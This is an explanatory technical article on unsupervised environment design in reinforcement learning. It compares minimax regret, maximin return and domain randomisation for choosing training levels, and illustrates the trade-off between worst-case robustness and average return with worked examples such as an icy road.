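# Worst-case robustness and average return when training environments are chosen for an agent

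## How training levels are chosen, and for which objective

Unsupervised environment design is a family of machine learning methods that automatically choose an agent's training environments during training. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which means it acts in a simulated environment, collects numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns its observations into actions) to collect more. Such agents overfit easily, doing well in the environments they trained in but often failing in ones that differ only slightly, so which environments they see and how often matters a good deal.

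Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named and formalized the problem in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. One of their examples is a robot that has to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. A developer can easily list what may vary, such as where each object lies and which one sits on top of which, but may not know how often each arrangement occurs in the real warehouse. The developer therefore supplies the list, and the training system chooses which combinations to train on.

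### Levels, return and regret

Their main test bed was a maze on a 15 × 15 grid. A wall around the edge leaves 169 tiles, and the agent's starting point, the goal and up to 50 blocks can go on any of them. These positions are the free parameters of the environment. One complete setting of them is a level, and all the settings that the designer allows make up the level space. The agent sees only a 5 × 5 patch of tiles and the direction it faces, so it has to explore.

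The standard model for an agent with a limited view is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has states, actions, observations, rewards, a discount factor, and functions that determine how the state changes and what the agent sees of it. The underspecified version adds a set Θ of free parameters, and fixing them at some θ in Θ gives an ordinary POMDP. The parameters can describe a maze, but they can also describe other environments. For example, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, train four-legged robots on terrain described by eight numbers between 0 and 1, including slope steepness, stair height and trench width.

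The return of a policy π on a level θ is the discounted sum of rewards in an episode, and its expected value is

$$U_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies a little below 1 (0.995 in the mazes), so that early rewards count for more. Regret is the amount by which the agent falls short of the best return that any policy could expect on that level:

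$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} U_\theta(\pi') - U_\theta(\pi).$$

An agent can have a low return without having high regret. In a maze with no route to the goal, no policy can earn any reward, so the agent's return is as low as it can be but its regret is zero.

Regret compares the agent's return on a level with the best return any policy could get on that level alone. A policy specialized to one level can head straight for the goal from the first step, so an agent that must first find the goal falls short even if it searches perfectly. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work mainly with policies that observe the whole level. For these policies, average regret over any distribution of levels equals the best attainable average return minus the agent's own. This equality can fail when the agent sees only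 part of the level, because a single policy may be unable to match the best return on every level.

### Three decision rules

Decision theorists distinguish choice under risk, where the probabilities of the outcomes are known, from choice under ignorance, where they are not. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) illustrates the difference with an ice cream vendor who must order stock before knowing the weather. The table shows the vendor's profit in dollars and three ways of judging each order.

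| Order | Cold | Warm | Hot | Plain average | Lowest profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 250 | 200 | 150 | 200 | 150 | 600 |
| Medium | 200 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 250 |
| Large | 100 | 300 | 750 | 383 | 100 | 200 |

Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats all outcomes as equally likely and selects the order with the highest average profit, which is the medium one. Wald's maximin rule selects the order with the highest minimum profit, which here is also the medium one. Savage's minimax regret rule compares each profit with the best one possible in the same weather and selects the order with the smallest maximum shortfall. That is the large order, which never falls more than 200 dollars short, while the medium order earns 250 dollars less than the large one on a hot day.

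In a table with policies as rows and levels as columns, each decision rule corresponds to a way of choosing training levels. Domain randomisation follows Laplace's rule, which here means drawing levels from a fixed distribution, usually uniform, regardless of the agent's progress, so that the agent learns to do well on average. Under Wald's rule, an adversary picks the level where the current policy has the lowest return. *COvolve* (2026), in which language models write both the environments and the policies, uses the usual formula for the best policy against this adversary, $\arg\max_\pi \min_\theta U_\theta(\pi)$. Under Savage's rule, the adversary picks the level where the current policy has the highest regret, and the best policy against it is $\arg\min_\pi \max_\theta \text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)$.

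The correspondence extends beyond these three rules. Dennis and colleagues prove, for finite environments and deterministic policies, that nearly any sensible ranking of policies is equivalent to ranking them by average return on some distribution of levels, provided the distribution can depend on the policy being ranked. "Sensible" means little more than never preferring a policy whose best outcome is worse than the other's worst. So a designer who chooses how levels respond to the agent also chooses, knowingly or not, the objective the agent is trained for.

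### Level selection as a game

Minimax regret training is a two-player zero-sum game in which the agent picks a policy to minimise its regret and the adversary picks levels to maximise it. The agent needs no special training for this. As Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, the best achievable return on a given level does not depend on what the agent does, so an agent that maximises its return there also minimises its regret.

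If the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone, the agent's policy is a minimax regret policy, meaning that no other policy has a smaller maximum regret over the level space. Dennis and colleagues derive a more concrete guarantee for tasks with a clear line between success and failure. Suppose that some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, and that the rewards for success differ from one another by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure, as do the rewards for failure. Then a minimax regret policy also succeeds on all of those levels.

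Their own illustration has five levels. A cautious policy earns 75 on each. Five risky policies each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each policy. The cautious policy has a regret of 25 on every level, while each risky policy has a regret of 100 on the level it fails, so minimax regret selects the cautious policy. With the levels weighted equally, each risky policy averages 80. For any distribution over the five levels, at least one risky policy averages 80 or more, so guaranteeing success on every level lowers average return by at least 5 points.

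The condition on rewards is demanding. In the maze, an agent that reaches the goal at step M of at most T receives a reward of 1 − 0.9·M/T. This ranges from nearly 1 for a quick success to 0.1 for a success at the last step, and failure earns 0. Rewards for success can therefore differ by up to 0.9, while the lowest is only 0.1 above the reward for failure. The theorem does not cover this reward, though a minimax regret policy may still solve the mazes.

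*SPADE* (2026) applies the same game to an agent that reasons and a designer that builds its environments. In this setting, the agent has zero regret in every environment at every equilibrium without randomised strategies. The result relies on assumptions which guarantee that one policy is optimal in every environment. Such a policy has both the best average return and the best worst case, so the two objectives can conflict only when no single policy is optimal in every environment.

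All these guarantees are conditional, and recent work still states them that way. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), for example, the agent can solve all solvable levels if both players reach equilibrium and the rewards meet the conditions. Monette and colleagues doubt that the usual methods reach equilibrium. The original proof treats the agent as choosing from a finite list of deterministic policies, but real agents are neural networks that change by small gradient steps, and the minimax theorem behind the proof need not hold for them. Monette and colleagues instead let the adversary adjust the probabilities of a finite set of levels, with a bonus for spreading them out. They can then prove convergence to a point where neither side can improve much by a small step, which is a weaker result than convergence to a Nash equilibrium.

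### PAIRED, 2020

Computing regret directly requires knowing the best policy for each new level. Dennis and colleagues avoided this requirement by adding a second agent. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three neural networks from scratch: the protagonist, which is the agent the designer cares about; the antagonist, which is the second agent; and an adversary that generates levels.

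1. The generator places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks, one object per step.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in the finished maze.
3. The system estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The generator and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

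In some of the experiments both agents learned from the ordinary maze reward instead, and only the generator from the regret estimate.

The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents score zero in it. Among mazes that only the antagonist solves, the easy ones give the generator the most reward, because an antagonist that needs a tenth of the allowed steps scores 0.91 and one that needs half of them scores 0.55. The generator is therefore rewarded most for proposing the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, and for moving on to harder ones as the protagonist learns, so a curriculum should emerge without anyone designing it.

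PAIRED provably yields a minimax regret policy if its three networks are at equilibrium and the generator and antagonist are also playing their best joint response to the protagonist, as if they were one player. Without this coordination, Dennis and colleagues can show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which guarantees little if the antagonist is weak. Jiang mentions equilibria in which the protagonist and antagonist both solve one task perfectly and the generator proposes only that task.

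### Robust prioritised level replay, 2021

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) replaces the learned generator with a random source of levels and selects which ones to keep. The system stores levels in a buffer, each with a score that stands in for regret. Before every episode, it randomly chooses between scouting and replay. In a scouting episode, the agent plays a new random level without updating its policy, and the system scores the level and stores it if the score is high enough. In a replay episode, the system draws a stored level, favouring high scores, and the agent plays it and updates its policy. The system then rescores the level. Once the agent has mastered a level, the level's score drops and other levels take its place.

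The earlier, non-robust version of prioritised level replay also let the agent learn from the scouting episodes, which use random levels. Jiang and colleagues removed those updates on theoretical grounds, arguing that they pull the policy towards doing well on typical random levels at the expense of robustness. If a share q of the training episodes comes from random levels, the equilibrium policy's worst-case regret can exceed the lowest achievable by up to 2q times the range of possible returns, and for every q some environments come within a constant factor of this bound. The bound is zero when the agent never trains on random levels. When half of the training is on random levels and returns lie between 0 and 1, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can never exceed 1.

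Both methods are still standard. Gilewicz and colleagues include them, along with domain randomisation, among the fourteen training schemes in their benchmark for walking robots. The table lists them with the return-minimising adversary, which Dennis and colleagues built by removing the antagonist from PAIRED.

| Scheme | Source of new levels | Replay | Score that selects levels | Decision rule |
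|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Fixed random draw | No | None | Insufficient reason |
| Return-minimising adversary | Learned generator | No | Minus the agent's return | Maximin return |
| PAIRED | Learned generator | No | Antagonist's return minus protagonist's | Minimax regret |
| Robust prioritised level replay | Fixed random draw | Yes | Stand-in for regret | Minimax regret |

### Which levels count

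The level space, the training distribution and the intended distribution are easy to confuse. The level space is a set of levels, with no information about how often each one occurs. The training distribution is how often the agent trains on each level, and when an adversary chooses the levels, it shifts as the agent changes. The intended distribution is how often each level occurs in the agent's intended use, and it may not resemble either of the others.

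A blog post, *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difference with an agent that must find its way out of caves. In the caves of interest, plants grow near the exit and lava lies deep inside, so the agent does well to follow the plants. However, the level space contains every arrangement of tiles, including caves with lava at the exit, and an adversary can choose those caves if the agent finds them harder. Jiang and colleagues also warn that if the free parameters do not describe the target domain well enough, no selection method can be expected to produce a robust agent for it.

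Each rule draws on a different one of the three. The minimax regret policy depends on the level space alone, so a designer who admits one more level can change the policy even if that level never occurs in use. Domain randomisation optimises the average over its own sampling distribution, which coincides with the intended one only if the designer knows the latter or happens to guess it. The agent's eventual users experience the intended distribution. Writing P for it, the cost in average return of a policy π is

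$$\max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\left[U_\theta(\pi')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\left[U_\theta(\pi)\right].$$

For the ice cream vendor who follows Savage's rule, this cost is about 17 dollars a day when the three kinds of weather are equally common. If eight days in ten are cold and the rest are split evenly between warm and hot, the rule still picks the large order and the cost rises to 75 dollars a day. We can likewise ask how much average return, if any, a trained agent gives up for protection against the worst level.

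## When the worst-case and average objectives pick different policies

Training for the smallest worst-case regret does not reduce average return when one policy is optimal on every level. That policy has zero regret on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, and every minimax regret policy must also have zero regret on every level. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the case in which minimax regret works well.

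The two objectives can therefore conflict only when the minimax regret value,

$$V = \min_\pi \max_\theta \text{Regret}(\pi,\theta),$$

is above zero. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this happens whenever two levels have no optimal policy in common. It can also happen when every pair of levels has one. In the five-level example of Dennis and colleagues, where a cautious policy earns 75 everywhere and each of five risky policies earns 100 on all levels but one, any two levels share three optimal policies. No policy is optimal on all five, so V is positive.

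### Why one policy may not be enough

Levels that require different behaviour cause no problem if the agent can tell them apart. A policy maps observations to actions, so a single policy can turn left in one maze and right in another, as long as the two look different by the time the agent reaches the junction. Beukman and colleagues use a pair of T-shaped mazes that look the same to the agent but have different optimal behaviours, so any policy is suboptimal in at least one of them.

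Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, work out when the frequency of levels matters to an agent in the middle of an episode. Let τ be the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. The expected return from that point on is an average over the levels that are still possible:

$$U(\pi\mid\tau) = \sum_\theta P(\theta\mid\tau)\,U_\theta(\pi\mid\tau), \qquad P(\theta\mid\tau) \propto P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta).$$

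If the history τ fits only one level, that level has probability 1 given τ, however often it appeared in training. The best continuation is then the same under every training distribution that includes the level. If several levels fit τ, their probabilities given τ depend on their training frequencies P(θ), so changing those frequencies can change the best action.

In practice, an agent often can't identify the level from its history until too late. V is positive in almost any maze task with a limited view, because an agent that must search for the goal does worse than one that heads straight for it. The conflict may still be small, because a few wasted steps may add little regret.

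A limited policy class can produce the same conflict even if the agent's observations would be enough to avoid it. A policy without memory cannot use the fact that the car skidded two bends ago. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) studies a closely related problem, in which the planner knows only a set of possible cost and transition functions, as when a patient may respond to medical treatment differently from the average one. When the uncertain quantities depend on one another, the best policy generally has to remember the past, so a planner restricted to memoryless policies may face a trade-off that a less restricted one could avoid. A neural network too small to represent good behaviour on two kinds of terrain may face the same trade-off.

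### An icy road

Jiang and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a self-driving car that trains on too many icy roads and then drives slowly in fair weather. A version with two levels, a dry road and an icy one, and invented returns can be solved by hand. The car must choose its speed before it can see whether there is ice. Driving fast returns 10 on the dry road and −10 on the icy road. Driving slowly returns 6 on the dry road and 4 on the icy road. Where the car will be used, 5% of roads are icy.

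Driving fast averages 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9.0, and driving slowly averages 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 4 = 5.9. Driving fast is therefore the best policy for the intended distribution. Its regret is zero on dry roads and 14 on icy ones, while driving slowly has a regret of 4 on dry roads and zero on icy ones.

The maximin rule picks driving slowly, which never returns less than 4. Mixing the two speeds would not help, because any chance of driving fast lowers the return on ice.

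Minimax regret does require a mixture. If the car drives fast with probability q, its regret is 4(1 − q) on a dry road and 14q on an icy one. Raising q lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives q = 2/9 and V = 28/9, or about 3.11.

| Policy | Return, dry | Return, icy | Average at 5% ice | Largest regret | Cost in average return |
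|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | −10 | 9.0 | 14 | 0 |
| Always slow (maximin return) | 6 | 4 | 5.9 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Fast with probability 2/9 (minimax regret) | 6.89 | 0.89 | 6.59 | 3.11 | 2.41 |

Minimax regret often selects a randomised policy, such as tossing a coin to decide how fast to drive. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, applies the rule to an even-money bet and finds that it recommends tossing a fair coin to decide whether to bet. Rigter and colleagues likewise note that hedging generally requires randomised policies. If the designer allows only deterministic policies, minimax regret picks driving slowly and the loss rises from 2.41 to 3.1. Randomising helps only against the worst case, because a mixture's average return is a weighted mean of its components' averages and so cannot exceed the best of them.

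The adversary must also choose the road before the coin lands. Rigter and colleagues simplify their planning problem by letting the adversary react to each action, and they show that this can overstate the maximum regret when the uncertain quantities depend on one another. On the icy road, such an adversary would wait for the car to pick a speed, then choose ice for a fast car and a dry surface for a slow one. The car could then do no better than always driving slowly, with a regret of 4. In the maze tasks, the adversary finishes the level before the episode starts, so although it can learn how often the agent makes each choice, it does not see the next one in advance.

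Better information reduces the conflict between the two objectives. Suppose the car has an ice sensor that is right 90% of the time on either kind of road. The minimax regret policy drives slowly when the sensor indicates ice, and otherwise drives fast with probability 0.8. The worst-case regret V falls from 3.11 to 1.12. The policy averages 8.58, which is 0.67 below the best attainable average of 9.25. Without the sensor, the gap was 2.41.

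The maximin policy does not use the sensor, because a car that ever drove fast on a reading of "dry" would sometimes drive fast on ice, and its return there would drop below 4. The policy still averages 5.9, but a better policy is now available, so its shortfall from the best average rises to 3.35. Savage objected to maximin because it can disregard evidence in this way. In his example, a man suspects that his ladder is defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one loses 1 in either case, while using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Under maximin he throws the ladder away, no matter how many tests suggest that it is sound.

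Decision theorists have also compared such rules by the axioms they satisfy, as Milnor (1951) did in *Games Against Nature*. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that his axioms still single out maximin when different states allow different payoffs, as long as the ranges of payoffs overlap. If some states always give lower payoffs than all the others, a rule can ignore those states and still satisfy the axioms. The icy road seems to be such a case, since the best return on ice is 4 and the worst on a dry road is 6. The axioms alone would then not require driving slowly. Puppe and Schlag find that minimax regret depends on overlap in a similar way.

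### The least favourable distribution

So far the adversary has responded to the agent's policy. The adversary can instead commit first to a frequency of ice, and the agent then picks the best policy for it. If a share p of roads is icy, the average regret is 14p for driving fast and 4(1 − p) for driving slowly. The agent picks the policy with the smaller regret, so the adversary maximizes that regret by making the two equal, at p = 2/9. The average regret is then 28/9, which equals V.

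*Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) defines the general quantity. The minimum Bayesian regret of a distribution is the lowest average regret that any policy can achieve under it, and the worst-case minimum Bayesian regret is the largest such value over all distributions. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this equals V when the levels, states and actions are finite, the reward function is known and episodes have a fixed length:

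$$\max_P \min_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}[\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)] = \min_\pi \max_\theta \text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = V.$$

A distribution that attains the maximum on the left is called least favourable. Every minimax regret policy is a best response to it. Such a policy has a regret of at most V on every level, so its average regret is also at most V. No policy has an average regret below V under the least favourable distribution. Because the best return on each level is fixed, the policy with the lowest average regret also has the highest average return. A minimax regret policy therefore loses no average return if the intended distribution is the least favourable one. With two roads in nine icy, the mixed policy averages 5.56, and no policy does better.

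Always driving fast and always driving slowly also average 5.56 at that frequency, so an agent that trained only on the least favourable distribution could settle on any of the three policies. If it settled on driving fast, its largest regret would be 14. Only the mixed policy has the same regret on both roads. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) calls such a policy equalising. Training leads to it only if the adversary can change the frequency of ice whenever the agent chooses one speed too often.

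Kleine Buening and colleagues stress that the least favourable distribution need not be uniform. On the icy road, a uniform distribution would make half the roads icy. Driving slowly would then average 5 and driving fast would average 0, so a car trained by uniform domain randomisation would learn to drive slowly. At the true rate of 5%, that lowers average return by 3.1, more than the 2.41 reduction under minimax regret. A designer who trains for the average but guesses the frequencies badly can do worse on average than one who trains for the worst case.

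### A bound on the cost

The minimax regret value also limits how much average return a minimax regret policy can lose. Let P be the intended distribution and let $\pi_P$ be the best policy for it. For any other policy π, the best return on each level cancels out of the difference between the two average regrets, and this leaves an identity that Kleine Buening and colleagues state:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)] = \mathbb{E}_P[\text{Regret}(\pi_P,\theta)] + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P[U_\theta(\pi_P)] - \mathbb{E}_P[U_\theta(\pi)]}_{\text{cost in average return}}.$$

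Regret is never negative, so the cost is at most the average regret of π. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the cost is also at most the largest regret of π. For a minimax regret policy the largest regret is V, and therefore

$$\text{cost in average return} \le V.$$

The proof assumes that every level the agent meets in use belongs to the level space, but it assumes nothing about how often each level occurs. If the designer left some levels out, the agent's regret on those can be larger than V, and so can the loss in average return.

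In the icy road example, the bound is 3.11 and the loss in average return is 2.41. The difference of 0.70 is the average regret of the best policy, which drives fast and has a regret of 14 on 5% of roads. The next table gives each policy's loss at other frequencies of ice.

| Share of icy roads | Always fast | Always slow | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4 | 3.11 |
| 5% | 0 | 3.1 | 2.41 |
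| 22.2% (two in nine) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 100% | 14 | 0 | 3.11 |

The minimax regret policy reaches the bound when all roads are dry and when all are icy, so no smaller bound could hold for every distribution. The table also shows that regret can reach 14 under the policy of always driving fast if the frequencies differ greatly from what the designer expected, while under the minimax regret policy it never exceeds 3.11.

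Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much the designer knows. Savage thought the rule tends to be acceptable when V, the most that someone following it can lose, is small compared with what other serious options could lose in states that are at least somewhat credible. Someone who follows the rule can then answer any rival proposal by pointing to this limit. Savage argued that problems with such a small V arise mainly because people can often make an easy observation before they decide, as with the ice sensor above.

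Savage also gave a case in which the rule is plainly unsuitable because it makes no use of what people know about the probabilities. A person following the rule would toss a coin if offered an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970, although Savage expected his readers in 1954 to consider betting against obsolescence a very sound investment. Similarly, a designer who followed the rule despite having good records showing ice on 5% of roads would give up 2.41 points, or 27% of the attainable average, to guard against frequencies that the records make unlikely. Savage had become more critical by the second edition, and in its preface he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

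Some designers would accept the loss in average return even if they knew the frequencies exactly, because they care about performance on icy trips beyond its effect on the average. An objective between the average and the worst case might suit them better.

### Return among policies that succeed

For tasks with a clear line between success and failure, a minimax regret policy succeeds on every solvable level if two conditions hold (Theorem 1 of Dennis and colleagues), which may seem to remove the conflict between the two objectives. The first condition is that some single policy succeeds on all solvable levels. The second is that rewards for successes differ from each other by less than G, the gap between the worst success and the best failure, and that rewards for failures do too. The policy in the first condition and the best policy for a given level both succeed if the level is solvable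 and both fail if it isn't, so their rewards always differ by less than G. The first policy's largest regret is therefore below G. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least G there, so it cannot be a minimax regret policy.

This determines whether the agent succeeds, but not how much it earns when it does. Another policy in the five-level example could earn 75 on one level and 95 on the other four. Like the cautious policy, it always succeeds and has a maximum regret of 25, so minimax regret does not distinguish between them. But with the levels weighted equally, the new policy averages 91 and the cautious one averages 75.

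The theorem also depends on each policy either succeeding or failing on a given level. In the original example, without the added policy, an agent that may randomise can choose among the five risky policies with equal probability. Its expected return is then 80 on every level and its regret is 20, which is less than the cautious policy's 25. Minimax regret therefore selects the random mixture, although it fails in one episode out of five. The theorem still technically holds, because an expected return of 80 is within the range for success, but it does not guarantee that the agent succeeds every time. When the levels are equally common, the mixture also has the highest attainable average return, so guaranteeing success lowers the average here.

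### Conflict, ties and incomplete training

A trained agent can fall short of the best attainable average in ways that call for different remedies.

The car loses the 2.41 points on the icy road because the two objectives conflict. The minimax regret policy is unique, so a better training algorithm would only find it more reliably. To recover the loss, the designer has to change the problem, for instance by giving the car a sensor or memory, removing levels that never occur in use, or choosing another objective.

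An agent can also lose average return when policies tie on worst-case regret and the choice among them is arbitrary. Suppose some roads are covered in gravel, which the car can see, so it can slow down there without changing how it drives on other roads. Driving slowly on gravel returns 7 and driving fast returns 5. Driving fast therefore has a regret of 2, which is below the 3.11 that the car cannot avoid elsewhere, so a policy can drive fast on gravel and still be a minimax regret policy. If 30% of roads are gravel, that policy averages 0.6 less than an otherwise identical policy that drives slowly on gravel.

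Beukman and colleagues point out that minimax regret offers no formal way to choose between tied policies, and that chance and initialisation usually determine which one training reaches. An adversary's search for the highest regret also does not favour gravel roads, so the car may stop improving on them. Savage had noticed such ties and wanted a further criterion to break them. He required the chosen act to be admissible, meaning that no alternative does at least as well in every state and better in some. This would rule out driving fast on gravel without raising the worst-case regret.

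Finally, training may never reach the equilibrium that the guarantees assume. Suppose the car and the adversary take turns, each playing the best response to the other's last choice. If the car drives fast, the adversary selects ice, so the car switches to driving slowly. The adversary then selects a dry road, the car drives fast again, and the cycle repeats forever. The policy the designer gets depends on when training stops. Driving fast averages 9.0 with a largest regret of 14, while driving slowly averages 5.9 with a largest regret of 4. If training stops when the car is driving fast, the agent has a higher average return than minimax regret would give, but a much larger worst-case regret.

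Real training uses smaller steps, but Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge. Their experiments with PAIRED also suggest that the assumptions behind its guarantee matter in practice. They tried two variants that break the coordination between the antagonist and the level generator. One used populations of agents and generators, and the other used whichever of two agents was doing better as the antagonist. Agents trained with either variant solved less complex mazes and transferred less well to new ones than agents trained with PAIRED. The variants also differ from PAIRED in other ways, so lost coordination may not fully explain the results.

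The bound on the loss can sometimes help to separate these cases. On levels inside the level space, a minimax regret policy loses at most V, whether the cause is a conflict or a tie, so a larger loss there means that training did not find such a policy. For example, if no road is icy, a car that always drives slowly loses 4 points, which exceeds the bound of 3.11. At 5% ice the same car loses 3.1, just under the bound, so its average return alone would not reveal that training had gone wrong.

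## Adversaries that minimise the agent's return

A minimax regret policy loses at most V in average return, where V is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. A policy trained for maximin return has no such guarantee, because an adversary that only minimises the agent's return does not distinguish levels where the agent could do better from levels where every policy does badly.

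### Why training ends up on unsolvable levels

In the maze task, failure earns 0 and success earns between 0.1 and nearly 1. If the adversary's reward is minus the agent's average return, the most it can get is 0. An untrained agent rarely finds the goal, so at first almost any maze gives the adversary close to its maximum. As the agent learns to solve some of the easy mazes, the adversary loses reward on those and builds fewer of them. Hard mazes also lose the adversary reward once the agent learns to solve them, but the agent can never reach a goal that is walled off, so the adversary gradually shifts towards mazes of that kind.

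The agent can't learn anything there. Its policy has adjustable weights φ, and training moves them in the direction that raises the expected return:

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(\tau)\right].$$

Here τ is everything that happens in one episode, R(τ) is its return and $p_\phi(\tau)$ is its probability under the current policy. If the agent cannot reach the goal, R(τ) is 0 in every episode, so the gradient is also 0. A fixed penalty for failure would not help, because every episode would still have the same return. The probabilities of all episodes add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so a constant return gives a gradient of 0.

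The adversary already earns its maximum, so the game has reached a Nash equilibrium, even though the agent may be unable to solve any maze.

A regret-maximising adversary gets no reward from an unsolvable maze, but such mazes can still slow its early training. Dennis and colleagues tried a PAIRED generator that filled the grid tile by tile, and its agents solved mazes with paths of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version they adopted. They suspect that the untrained generator produced mostly unsolvable mazes, which gave it no regret to learn from.

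### Nothing to gain above the poorest level

Suppose the designer removes every unsolvable maze and lets the agent see the whole grid. The slowest remaining maze takes half of the allowed steps, so its best possible reward is 0.55 without discounting, and no policy's lowest return can be higher. An agent that solves this maze as fast as possible and earns at least 0.55 in every other maze is therefore optimal under maximin, even if in one of those it spends half of the allowed steps reaching a goal right next to it.

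The icy road example shows how much average return a maximin policy can lose. With a perfect ice sensor, the car can drive fast on dry roads for a return of 10 and slowly on icy ones for a return of 4. If 5% of roads are icy, it averages 9.7 and has no regret on either road. But driving slowly on a dry road returns 6, which is more than any policy can get on ice, so always driving slowly is also a maximin policy. It averages 5.9, which is 3.8 less. The adversary would not correct this, because it would keep choosing icy roads.

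Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version for policies that observe the whole level. If α is the best possible return on the poorest levels, then some maximin policy earns, on every other level, only the lowest achievable return that is at least α. On the icy road, α is 4 and the lowest such return on dry roads is 6, which gives the average of 5.9. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not how often training would find it.

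Maximin can also rank the less useful policy strictly higher. In an example by Dennis and colleagues with two levels, one policy earns 0 on both, while another earns 100 on the first and −1 on the second, where neither policy can succeed. Maximin selects the first policy because its worst return is 0 rather than −1. This choice lowers average return unless the first level makes up less than about 1% of the intended distribution.

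### Experiments with mazes

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation, a return-minimising adversary, and a version of that adversary that used populations of agents and adversaries. Only PAIRED kept producing mazes with longer and longer solvable routes. Agents trained against either version of the return-minimising adversary solved mazes of about the same length as agents trained on random levels did.

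The researchers then tested the agents in new mazes without further training, running ten trials for each of five training runs. In a hand-designed labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, agents trained against the return-minimising adversary in 10%, and agents trained with domain randomisation in none. In another difficult maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. The 10% figure represents 5 of 50 trials, so a single training run could account for all the successes.

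These two mazes test transfer to hard cases, not average return over ordinary levels. A simpler test with 50 blocks comes closer to measuring average return. All the methods did fairly well on it, but agents trained with the return-minimising adversary did significantly worse than the others. They lost some performance on easy levels and gained little on hard ones.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a more complete failure with newer methods. In one of their environments a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and in another it collects keys to open chests. They took robust prioritised level replay and two versions of ACCEL, a related method that also creates levels by editing stored ones, and replaced the regret score with the negative of the agent's latest average return. They did this to test whether the change would stop the mouse from learning the wrong goal, such as running to the corner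 where the cheese usually lies. None of the training produced a policy that was capable on any kind of level. Domain randomisation did well on the ordinary mazes with cheese in the corner, so the loss in average return was nearly total.

Training went wrong because the buffers quickly filled with levels on which the agent's estimated return was zero. For most training distributions in the cheese task, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with cheese in the corner. The unsolvable share of the buffer fell to around half as more of the random mazes had cheese elsewhere, but only about 7% of random mazes with cheese elsewhere are unsolvable.

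Abdel Sadek and colleagues think the main cause was that the agent got no reward to learn from, which can happen on solvable levels too. An untrained mouse learns from mazes where it sometimes reaches the cheese by chance, and a return-minimising score ranks those mazes low. Removing only the unsolvable mazes might therefore not be enough.

### Small disturbances to a fixed task

Robust reinforcement learning also uses the maximin objective, often with better results. Its adversary leaves most of the task unchanged and disturbs it within limits the designer sets.

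In a robust Markov decision process, the limit applies to the probabilities that determine how the state changes. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022) starts from nominal probabilities $P_0$, the designer's best model of the task, and allows the adversary any probabilities P within a distance ρ of them. Writing $J_P(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy under P, the objective is

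$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P:\, d(P,P_0)\le\rho} J_P(\pi).$$

When ρ is 0, the adversary can do nothing and the agent trains on the nominal task as usual. A larger ρ protects against larger modelling errors but makes the objective more pessimistic.

Researchers usually assume rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose independently in each state. This rules out any parameter that affects the transitions from two different states, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). For example, friction may affect every bend in a road, but a rectangular adversary could make one bend slippery and the next dry if that most reduced the agent's return. Researchers make this assumption mainly for computational convenience. Without it, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, according to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

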